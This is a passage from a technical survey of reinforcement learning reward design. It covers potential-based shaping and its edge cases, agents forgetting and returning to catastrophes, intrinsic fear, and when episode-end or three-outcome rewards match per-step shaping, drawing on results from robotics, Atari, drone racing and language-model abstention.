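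Making the potential smaller fixes this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how large it can be if the agent's first experience of each ending is to push it the right way. When the goal is worth 1, everything else is worth 0 and the agent's initial estimates are zero, the potential has to stay between 0 and 1. With a potential of a tenth of a point per metre, the robot at metre 9 gets +0.1 for reaching the door and −0.9 for being destroyed. The two rewards still differ by 1 point, but now they have opposite signs. Müller and Kudenko point out that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the true reward, since shaping cannot create one.

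Many designers use negative potentials, such as minus the distance to the goal. Ending the episode then adds shaping reward instead of removing it. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava map, the straight-line potential starts at −1 and rises to 0 at the goal. An agent halfway there has a potential of −0.5, so stepping into lava gives it +0.5 at once, while the best ordinary step gives about +0.12. The lava has no long-run advantage, because an agent that continues to the goal receives the same total shaping reward plus the true reward, but an untrained agent has not yet learned to account for those later rewards.

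Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would increase deaths early in training, and it did. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, for agents that could see an area of 7×7 or 5×5 squares.

| Potential | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest path to the goal | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight line to the goal | 53.3% | 58.2% |

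The refund may not be the only cause of the extra deaths. The straight-line potential ignores obstacles, so it also draws the agent towards the lava, while the shortest-path potential leads it through the opening. With the 7×7 view, agents trained with the shortest-path potential eventually succeeded in 93% of episodes, compared with 76% without shaping and 61% with the straight-line potential. A potential can therefore cause more deaths during training and still produce a better agent. Those deaths hardly matter in a simulator, but each one matters when a robot learns in the real world.

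### Withdrawing bonuses that have no potential

Some bonuses depend on more than the state. Curiosity bonuses, for example, reward an agent for visiting places it rarely sees, so they depend on the whole history of training. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extend the method to such bonuses in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The agent receives the bonuses as usual until the last step, which subtracts their total, scaled up to undo the discounting. They prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged as long as no bonus depends on what the agent does later.

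Most curiosity bonuses are positive, so withdrawing them at the end of an episode makes the last reward very negative. In practice, agents learned from this that the places they reach late in an episode are bad, though those are often the places they most need to explore. In a small test where agents had to walk along the edge of a cliff, they never reached the goal, whether the bonus was withdrawn or kept.

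Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each payment, so that both the ordinary payments and the final one average about zero. With this change, the cliff walkers did as well as agents with no bonus. In a harder task, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, the strongest bonus they tried gave these results:

| Treatment of the bonus | Training steps needed | Steps per episode afterwards |
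|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51 |
| Kept by the agent | 6.07 million | 62 |
| Withdrawn at the end | never learned | – |
| No bonus | never learned | – |

With a weaker bonus and a lower discount factor, agents that kept the bonus learned slightly faster than those in the first row, so the correction does not always save time.

A later paper from the same group found that the method breaks down in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents rarely earn any points without a bonus for exploring. The final payment is

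$$-\frac{U_0}{\gamma^{N-1}}$$

where $U_0$ is the discounted total of the earlier bonuses. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the division multiplies that total by about 23,000. Agents trained this way never scored a point, although Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. Repaying each bonus one step later worked better, but still worse than leaving the bonus uncorrected. (A potential that depends on the state doesn't explode like this. The agent pays the interest as it goes, so the last payment is never larger than the potential itself.)

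The alternative method keeps separate estimates of the true reward and the bonus each action will bring, rather than trying to make the bonuses cancel. If the bonus would make an action look better when it is worse for the true reward, the method cuts the bonus just enough to prevent this. Over 20 runs, a version that gradually phased in the correction scored higher than uncorrected curiosity. In practice, the method's guarantee is weaker than that of the cancelling sum because it depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. But agents with uncorrected curiosity tend to seek out dangerous situations in this game, a habit researchers call "dancing with skulls".

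### Initial estimates and time limits

Wiewiora proves that potential-based shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates, because the agent makes the same updates throughout learning either way. This explains why shaping does not change the best policy, which does not depend on the initial estimates. It also explains why shaping can fail to help, since the potential is added to whatever initial estimates the agent already has.

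Müller and Kudenko show how much an agent's starting estimates matter. They used an ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25×25 grid, so every right move earned a total reward of exactly zero and every wrong move earned less. Agents whose estimates started at 0 learned the route quickly, though their results were unsteady at first. Agents that started at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps. When estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it settles on one. When they start too low, trying almost any action raises its estimate, so the agent keeps repeating whichever one it tried first.

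One way to correct such mismatches is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final one. In a task with a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.95, the constant is −20. This makes every ending attractive to the agent, because the last step then adds about 20 points to its reward. Episodes that ran out of time after 250 steps were also affected, and some agents learned to return to the square where an earlier episode had been cut off, as if it had been the goal. In this task, an agent with the right constant learned either very quickly or not at all.

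Researchers differ on how to set the potential when an episode reaches its time limit. Grześ treats any point where the episode stops as an ending, so its potential must be zero. Müller and Kudenko do the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential of the last state. Both approaches can be right, depending on whether the time limit is a true ending or a truncation. At a true ending, a nonzero potential would distort the return. After a truncation, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the last state. With shaping, that estimate is the state's value without shaping minus its potential, so setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

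An error here matters less in long episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's maps, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments also produced a failure that nobody has explained. On the map with a wall and no lava, all 10 agents without shaping learned, but 3 of the 10 agents with the 5×5 view and the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned. A negative potential gives a small reward at every step, even for standing still, and before discounting the failed agents collected more reward by running out of time than by reaching the goal. This doesn't seem to fully explain the failure, because 2 of 10 agents still never learned when the potential was shifted so that standing still was penalised.

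### Potentials that change during training

Recent systems often use a learned potential instead of a hand-written one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential with a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving it throughout training. The paper relies on an earlier proof that a potential may change over time without changing the best policy. *Length Value Model* (2026), on predicting how much text a language model still has to write, cautions, however, that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy.

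Even when the potential changes during training, the progress rewards in an episode still cancel if each step subtracts exactly the potential that the previous step added. However, the agent learned its value estimates under an older potential, so they no longer match the rewards it now receives. A changing potential can therefore leave the best policy unchanged but make it harder to find.

Other parts of a modern training system can also weaken the guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists stored experience and reward rescaling among the things designers have to check. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, credits each step according to how much it improves the answer the model would give at that point. This credit is a change in potential, but TACO then rescales rewards across a group of attempts,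 so the paper presents the theory as an argument for its design, not as a guarantee. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) stays closer to the original conditions by using the same discount factor in the shaping and the return and setting the final potential to zero.

Not every new system uses this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies reward functions written by language models and does not claim that they preserve the best policy. It warns that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which path the agent prefers, because no later penalty cancels it.

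## Why do trained agents return to catastrophes they were already punished for?

An agent can return to a catastrophe it had learned to avoid, even when the penalty is large enough to make careful behaviour the best policy. As the agent improves, catastrophes disappear from its recent experience. Its neural network then stops assigning low values to dangerous states, and rewards for progress lead the agent back to them. A few new catastrophes make it careful again, and the cycle can repeat.

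Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe this problem and propose a remedy in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016). They imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to retain what it learned about avoiding them.

### How catastrophes drop out of the training data

A neural network computes the value of every state from the same weights, so training it on some states also changes its values for others. If an agent stops visiting the edge of a cliff, the network's low value for the edge can change, and only more training on the edge can correct it. An agent that keeps a table with a separate entry for each state doesn't have this problem, because the low value stays in the table even when the agent stops visiting the edge.

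The agent's behaviour determines which states it trains on. A deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps and each update uses 32 of them. While the agent crashes every 100 steps, more than a quarter of its updates include a crash. Once it crashes only every 200,000 steps, the buffer holds five crashes, and about one update in 6,000 includes one. If the agent then drives safely for a million steps, the buffer no longer holds any crashes.

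A bigger buffer only delays the agent's return to catastrophes. Even if the agent samples from everything it has done, crashes make up a shrinking share of the data. Lipton and colleagues point out that a larger penalty doesn't help either, because it has no effect once the crashes have left the buffer.

Progress rewards influence where the agent goes as it forgets past catastrophes. If a car gets more reward the faster it drives, and its recent data contain no crashes, the network is likely to predict that reward will keep rising with speed, even at speeds at which the car would crash.

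### A hill with a cliff at the top

Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, it moves 0.01 left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end of the hill, it falls and the episode ends.

The best policy is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A player that hovers around a height of 0.9 earns about 0.9 points per turn and almost never falls. A player that starts in the middle and always moves right earns about 38 points in 50 turns and then falls. The hovering player earns that much in 42 turns and can keep playing indefinitely.

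A DQN quickly learned to avoid falling. With further training, it collapsed to a policy of always going right, wherever it stood.

Lipton and colleagues saw something similar in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step. The DQN's rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) suggests that an agent that balances well may overwrite what it knew about tilted poles, because it sees almost nothing but upright ones. Similar agents learned a stable policy in Catcher, a game in which fruit falls from random places, so even a good player visits much of the state space. Forgetting may therefore be worst in tasks where good behaviour keeps the agent within a narrow range of states.

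### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, stores dangerous states where new experience cannot replace them. After each catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last few states before it (the number is called the fear radius) into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer.

A second network, the fear model, learns to predict the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within the fear radius. Half of its training examples come from the danger buffer, no matter how long ago the last catastrophe happened. Catastrophes are so rare that the buffer can keep them all.

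The fear model then changes what the DQN learns. Q-learning normally moves its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward plus the best estimated value from the next state $s'$. Intrinsic fear subtracts a charge from that target. Without discounting, the new target is

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's prediction, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a set amount called the fear factor. If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is $r - \lambda$. In Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40, so a step into a state with a predicted 50% chance of catastrophe cost the player 20 points, while no turn could earn more than 1. Training was more stable when $\lambda$ rose gradually from zero.

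The fear charge is a negative per-step reward, so per-step feedback can warn an agent about danger as well as guide it towards a goal. To provide the warning, the designer only has to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

### What the fear costs

The fear penalty is not a difference in potential between states, so it can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss when rewards are between 0 and 1. If a best policy for the original task spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, then the best policy under the penalty has an average reward per step on the original task that is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ lower.

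The proof starts with the policy that is best without the fear penalty. Adding the penalty lowers that policy's reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step. The policy that is best with the penalty earns at least this reduced reward. Removing the penalty can't lower the second policy's reward, because the penalty only subtracts reward.

With $\lambda = 40$ and a best policy that spends 0.1% of its time in danger, the loss is at most 0.04 points per step. At 2.5%, the limit is one point per step, which is the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem is therefore most useful when good behaviour stays well away from danger, and it gives little assurance for a racing car that has to pass close to the barriers to win.

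This result also assumes a perfect fear model. A second theorem shows that the extra loss from an imperfect one shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

### What the early experiments found

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. With a fear radius of 5 steps, the dangerous part of the hill was roughly the top 0.05, so agents gave up little reward by staying below it. In Cart-Pole, agents with intrinsic fear also did far better than ordinary DQNs.

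The results on three Atari games were more varied. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and lost fewer lives than agents without it. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often, perhaps because they had learned to trade lives for points.

The gain was largest on Freeway, though probably not because the fear model prevented forgetting. The agent has to get a chicken across a busy road and scores only when the chicken reaches the other side. The ordinary DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, so it had no good policy to forget. The fear model gave the agent feedback each time a car approached, long before the chicken first got across.

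Other researchers reported similar problems in the same period. *Trial without Error* attributes an ordinary agent's failure in its Atari experiments to forgetting. Another agent avoided every simple catastrophe because a person, and later a model trained to imitate that person, blocked its dangerous actions.

In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), Ferguson and Law trained a simulated vehicle with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its newest episodes. The vehicle still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps. It earned 1 point for reaching its target and lost 1 for a collision, with no reward for progress, so agents may return to a catastrophe even without progress rewards. Ferguson and Law suspected that the agent was forgetting what it had learned, but did not test for this. Noisy sensors and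 a randomly moving opponent could also have made some crashes unavoidable.

Showing the agent more catastrophes did not solve the problem in either study. Lipton and colleagues trained a DQN more often on catastrophic states and saw no improvement. Ferguson and Law restarted some episodes from situations that had previously led to a crash. The vehicle drove more cautiously, but its average reward stayed the same.

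*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) reports a later example. A DQN with a buffer of 1 million steps got much worse after about 4 million steps, which the paper attributes to old failures dropping out of the buffer. A PPO agent kept a success rate of 73% on the same task.

### Warnings that come too late

Lipton and colleagues first tried a short fear radius in Cart-Pole. Some agents balanced the pole for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five steps before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate predictions of 0.1 to 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from certain failure.

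The terms from *Safe Value Functions* help explain this. Suppose an agent fails ten steps after the move that dooms it, and the warning penalty covers only the last five steps. By the time the penalties begin, every action leads to failure, so they cannot help the agent choose. They can lower the estimated value of the fatal move only through the DQN's value estimates for the steps in between, which the DQN can forget. With a radius of 20, the penalties began early enough for the agents to correct their course.

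A long radius has its own drawback, because it marks many recoverable states as dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within a set time, and used the predictions to correct its actions. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. Predictions over 50 steps were harder to learn and tended to make the robot too cautious.

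*SAC-Loco* (2025) tests which states are recoverable. It stores states from up to 150 steps before a fall, restarts the simulation from each one with a policy trained for recovery, and labels the state by whether the robot stays up. The warning can then begin where recovery starts to fail, so the designer doesn't have to guess a radius.

Warnings can also come from a source that doesn't need to see the agent fail. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulated car according to how models trained on images and text assess the traffic around it. A fast model compares each overhead view with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving, and a larger model examines a series of camera images when something like a pedestrian is nearby. Collisions stayed rare even without an explicit collision penalty. Average collision severity was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the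 best earlier system of this kind. These warnings continue after the car has stopped crashing, since it still meets pedestrians, but they are only as good as the models' assessments.

### The value of a state after the end

Without a fear model or an added penalty, only the target for the last step directly records a catastrophe in a value-learning algorithm. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step it balances a pole, with a discount factor of 0.99, so balancing forever is worth 100 points. When the pole falls, the agent earns no further reward, so the target for the last step is 1. The low values of earlier, tilted states all come from that target. If falls disappear from the data, nothing keeps those values low.

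If every reward is negative, giving the final state the usual value of zero instead makes failure attractive, as in Kobayashi's pendulum experiments. His method starts from the network's estimate for the final state, as if the episode had continued, and subtracts a nonnegative amount. At a discount factor of 0.99, this amount is about an eighth of the sum of two gaps: the change in estimated value over the last step, and the difference between the estimate before that step and the value of receiving the last reward forever.

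For example, suppose the last reward is −1 and the estimates are −60 before the last step and −70 after it. The gaps are 10 and 40, so the method subtracts about 6 and the target is about −76. If the value after the last step were set to zero, as is usual, the target would be −1.

Kobayashi also tested the method on the pendulum's original, positive rewards, using two learning algorithms based on PPO and SAC (which uses a replay buffer). The table shows average scores over 12 runs.

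| Value after termination | PPO-based | SAC-based |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 8,662 |
| Network's own estimate | 1,031 | 9,357 |
| Deliberately low | 8,003 | 9,358 |

Scores varied widely between runs, especially for the PPO-based algorithm. In a second simulator, that algorithm scored 8,341 with a value of zero and 5,976 with the deliberately low value. Using the network's own estimate is risky because the agent gets no sign that it has failed. On the physical robot, whose reward did not depend on motor current, agents trained with this estimate kept overloading the motors.

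A lower terminal value penalizes each failure more strongly, but the algorithm still applies that value only to steps that end an episode. If those steps leave the replay buffer, the agent no longer trains on the penalty. Kobayashi's experiments concern badly designed rewards and do not test whether agents forget.

### Do current algorithms still forget?

Current algorithms still forget, but most of the recent evidence concerns forgetting in general, not the forgetting of rare catastrophes. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee et al., 2025) measures how much a network's predictions change when it trains on its own predictions, which contain no new information. By this measure, a DQN forgot while learning Cart-Pole, even though the task never changed. In the same study, networks on other tasks learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, so eliminating it could slow learning.

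The replay buffer also matters. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned a series of parking tasks, each at a different angle. PPO lost its earlier skills after each change of task, while SAC kept them only as long as enough old examples remained in its buffer. These agents forgot whole tasks, but examples of a rare crash can also drop out of a buffer.

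*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that several algorithms designed for safety were safer than methods designed to retain old skills, but forgot more. Ju and colleagues keep unsafe states in a separate buffer because they expect their predictor to forget old kinds of failure as falls become rare. They give this as a reason for the design, not as an experimental result. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a related problem in which a network trained to estimate danger only from a safe policy's actions rarely encounters the risky actions it will later have to evaluate.

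Even without forgetting, an agent can return to danger because it underestimates the harm. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety algorithms' estimates of future harm with the true values, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently too low. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm tends to pick one whose estimate is too low by chance. If two actions each have a true harm of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower estimate averages 9.

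Gao and colleagues' remedy resembles intrinsic fear. It adds a penalty for states similar to unsafe ones in its memory. This greatly reduced safety violations and worked better than adding the same penalty to every state. But the memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, so these results don't show whether a long-term memory of failures would help.

Penalties that adjust themselves during training can cause a similar cycle. Many safety algorithms raise the penalty when the agent breaks a limit and lower it when the agent stays within the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the adjustment lags behind the agent's behaviour, so training alternates between violations and excessive caution. In that case the penalty has become too small, even though the agent may still remember the danger.

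The training data can also contain too many catastrophes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a DQN earned 0.5 points per step for moving in the right direction and lost 50 for dying. Its performance repeatedly rose and collapsed, and it won only 10.6% of games after 10,000 episodes. The paper attributes this to a replay buffer full of deaths. With an extra 3 points for hitting question blocks, the DQN won 93.4% of games.

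*Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) also deals with the early stage of training, when failures are common. Its method stores the last steps before each fall and steers the robot away from similar situations. Simulated robots needed about a third less training on average, but this does not show whether they would forget a danger they had avoided for millions of steps. To test that directly, researchers would have to keep training a current algorithm long after the agent had become safe, with and without a permanent store of old failures, and compare how often catastrophes returned.

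Some designers avoid relying on the agent's memory. *SafeExplorer* (2026) keeps a separate recovery policy that takes over when a simulated robot is about to fall. On one four-legged robot, the recovery policy still intervened a little after 16 million steps, and keeping it available limited the number of falls.

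## When does episode-end reward do as well or better?

Episode-end reward can match or beat per-step reward when an untrained agent already reaches the goal occasionally. The agent then has successes to learn from, and no progress reward steers it towards a worse solution. However, most experiments that show this contain no catastrophes. If an agent can also destroy itself, the results depend heavily on how the final score for destroying itself compares with the score for leaving the task unfinished.

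### A reaching task with three rewards

Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, which is large in the easy version and small in the hard one. They used the three rewards described at the start: a guiding reward based on distance, a contact reward for being inside the target, and a minimum-time reward of −1 per step until the arm comes almost to rest on the target. They did 30 training runs with each reward, using SAC with the same settings throughout.

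The arms learned fastest with the guiding reward, somewhat more slowly with the contact reward, and slowest and least steadily with the minimum-time reward. But after training, the arms that had learned with the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast as those that had learned with the guiding reward in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard one, and they stayed on it longer.

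In the hard version, the minimum-time arms even scored higher on the guiding reward than the arms trained on it, so the guided arms hadn't found the best policy for that reward. The guiding reward made early progress easy, but training then settled on a mediocre way of reaching.

The tasks differ in more than their reward, though. Only the minimum-time task requires the arm to stop, and only that task ends on success. The others always run for 1,000 steps. Practice at stopping may have helped the arms trained on the minimum-time task stay on the target. Arms trained on the other tasks did poorly when tested on the minimum-time task, largely because they struggled to slow down.

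Unlike a reward that stays at zero until the end, the −1 at each step also encourages the agent to try new actions, even though only the episode's total separates a good attempt from a bad one. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports this effect in an extended version of MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With −1 per step, finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty. A reward given only at the goal may therefore do worse than the minimum-time results suggest.

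### How often an untrained agent has to succeed

Vasan and colleagues looked for an early sign that minimum-time training would work. They let untrained agents act at random for 20,000 steps and counted how often each one reached the goal. Agents that reached it more often later learned better, and reaching it about ten times seemed to be enough. At that rate, a replay buffer of 100,000 steps holds about 50 arrivals at the goal, and roughly one in eight training updates includes one of them.

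The number of hits depends on how long the agent can try before it must restart from a new position. A short limit cuts off attempts that might have succeeded, and a long one can leave the agent stuck somewhere unhelpful. On a real Franka robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits, while a 30-second limit gave about 8. In the minimum-time task, a restart does not end the episode, so the designer can adjust the limit without changing the task.

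With limits chosen this way, four real robots learned to reach targets from camera images after 1 to 4.5 hours of movement. Vasan and colleagues also compared the minimum-time and guiding rewards on two of these robots, both robotic arms. The minimum-time policies were only slightly faster, so the large advantage in simulation may not carry over to real machines.

The ten-hit rule fits Vastola and Rajan's finding that rare success slows learning far more than late reward does. The rule may also explain a failure in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), where an agent had to navigate to a goal. It received 2.5 points for arriving, lost 0.0001 per step, and earned reward whenever it shortened the remaining route. Without the reward for shortening the route, it failed completely. The paper attributes this to inaccurate value estimates, but an agent that almost never arrives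 by chance would have little to base those estimates on.

### Crystals and racing drones

*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rotates a crystal in an X-ray beam until the beam lines up with one of the crystal's axes of symmetry. One version earned reward at each step for reducing the remaining angle, while the other received −1 per step. Both earned 100 points for getting within 5 degrees. Over five training runs each, the version rewarded for reducing the angle learned faster, but both performed equally well by the end of training.

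This comparison used a cubic crystal, which needed the fewest rotations of the three crystal types in the study because several of its orientations count as aligned. A wrong rotation is also easy to undo.

In drone racing, where drones can crash, the results depend on the track. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared a per-step reward for getting closer to the next gate with a sparser reward for passing gates and completing laps. The sparser reward also deducted 2 points for a crash, so it is not purely an episode-end reward. The table shows results for drones trained alone, over 50 simulated runs of three laps each.

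| Track | Progress at every step | Gates and laps only |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% finished, 4.76 s per lap | 100% finished, 5.29 s per lap |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 98% finished, 5.72 s per lap |
| Complex | 98% finished, 5.68 s per lap | 94% finished, 6.42 s per lap |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On clear tracks, the progress reward produced faster drones. On tracks with obstacles, a drone has to fly away from the next gate before it can reach it, and Pasumarti and colleagues say the problem is that the progress reward penalises this detour. But the drone regains the lost reward as it flies back towards the gate, so without discounting, the detour doesn't lower its total reward. The drones probably stayed where they were because they hadn't discovered the detour, not because staying earned more reward.

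Pasumarti and colleagues then trained two drones against each other with the sparser reward. Passing a gate earned the leader 10 points and the follower 5, and the first drone to complete a lap got a 50-point bonus. These drones won 91% of their simulated races on average and were the only ones to complete the figure-eight with obstacles in real flight.

The drones also took less risk when they had less to gain from speed. On the complex track, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against an active rival, but only 8.7 after the rival had crashed. At the last gate it slowed from 8.3 to 5.4 metres per second. With the rival out, the drone no longer needed speed to secure the higher rewards, but it could still lose them by crashing.

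### Necessary steps that earn nothing

The number of rewards does not predict which of these tasks will be hard. Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that it matters more whether the agent gets a reward for the steps it cannot skip. They say a task has "zero-incentive dynamics" if every route to the goal passes through a bottleneck and the agent gets no reward for passing through it.

One example is a grid game in which four agents have to reach exits on the far side of laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour to let the others pass, but dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. Each gem collected and each exit reached earns 1 point. A death subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. Blocking or crossing a beam earns nothing.

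Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms on this game for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. Two were designed to find useful subgoals on their own, but they did no better than a simpler algorithm that earlier work had found unable to complete the game. When the agents also received a reward the first time each of them crossed each beam, all five algorithms solved the game. This reward was potential-based, so it didn't change the best policy.

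On a smaller map, the crossing reward came up to four steps late. Agents received the same number of rewards in every version, but the sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the policies they learned. So even a short delay can matter if the agent has to learn which of its actions earned the reward.

The penalty for death may make the game even harder, although the experiments did not test this. A fatal attempt to cross a beam loses a point immediately, while a successful one earns nothing until an agent collects a gem or reaches an exit. An inexperienced agent therefore has more reason to avoid the beams than to cross them.

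### When a wreck scores the same as a timeout

Many episode-end rewards treat all failures alike. *V-VLAPS* (2026), a planning method for robots that follow written instructions, gives an episode a reward of 1 for success and 0 for "failure or timeout". *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) proves that with such a reward, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal before a failure.

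That value doesn't depend on how the unsuccessful attempts end. Suppose one plan succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise runs out of time, while another succeeds 91% of the time and otherwise destroys the robot. An agent maximizing that value should choose the second plan because it succeeds more often, and more training would make it more likely to make this choice.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, used a similar score on real robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People label each episode as a success or a failure. The robot receives −1 per step, 0 on success and a large penalty for failure, so it has no incentive to fail early to avoid the per-step penalties. In the espresso task, taking longer than 200 seconds counts as the same outcome as spilling the coffee or dropping the filter holder: a failure.

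On some of the hardest tasks, the training more than doubled the number of tasks the robots completed per hour and cut their failure rate by about half. Their starting policy had already learned from human demonstrations, so they did not have to find success by chance. A separate network also learned from the labels to predict how many steps remained until success, which gave the robots feedback on individual actions. The results do not show how a hand-written progress reward would have compared.

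A score can also rank a worse failure above a milder one. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone to fly past obstacles to a goal. It received 2 points for arriving, 0.16 for leaving the permitted area, 0.08 for crashing and −1 for running out of time. Ignoring small rewards and penalties along the way, a drone that cannot reach its goal therefore scores 1.08 points more by crashing than by flying until the 40-second limit.

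This ranking gives an untrained drone a reason not to hover in one place. In simulation, with a top speed of 1 metre per second, 992 of 1,000 flights arrived and 8 crashed. At 6 metres per second, 878 arrived, 110 crashed and only one ran out of time. Faster drones have less time to avoid obstacles, so the scores may not have caused the crashes.

### Three outcomes with three scores

The designer can separate these failures by giving success 1 point, an unfinished task 0 and a catastrophe $-K$. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and ends in catastrophe with probability $q$, its expected score is

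$$p - Kq$$

If success scores 1 and catastrophe scores $-K$, an agent that can stop safely for a score of 0 should make the attempt only if success is more than $K$ times as likely as catastrophe. If every attempt ends in one or the other, the chance of success has to exceed $K/(1+K)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for 9 and 99% for 99. With no penalty, any chance of success justifies the attempt.

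*TIAR* (2026) derives the 50% threshold for language models that score +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. Declining corresponds to an unfinished task and a wrong answer to the catastrophe, although a wrong answer is usually far less serious.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this three-outcome score with a two-outcome one that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The table shows average results on four sets of questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents.

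| Final score | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two outcomes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three outcomes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-outcome score lowered the model's rate of correct answers by about 8 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 29 points. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

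The two-outcome model stopped declining to answer because of how it was trained. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Declining and answering wrongly both score −1, so training favours neither over the other. But a guess is sometimes correct and earns +1, which declining never does, so over many questions the model learns to guess.

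Adding declining as a third outcome also gives the agent a safe option, and training can get stuck on it. A model that is right 20% of the time averages −0.6 when it answers and 0 when it declines. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed three-outcome scores can lead a model to decline everything. All the sampled answers then get the same score, so learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of trap theoretically. The model in the table avoided it, perhaps because its correct answers outnumbered its wrong ones on many questions, which put the score for declining below the group's average.

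In robot navigation, success, collision and timeout are separate events, but a collision usually also resets the simulation. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) separates the penalty from the reset. The robot is penalised for each collision but stays in the same scene until it reaches a set number of collisions, so it gets more practice in the places where it fails. This suits a simulator, where the robot survives repeated collisions.

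### Learning a step reward from failures

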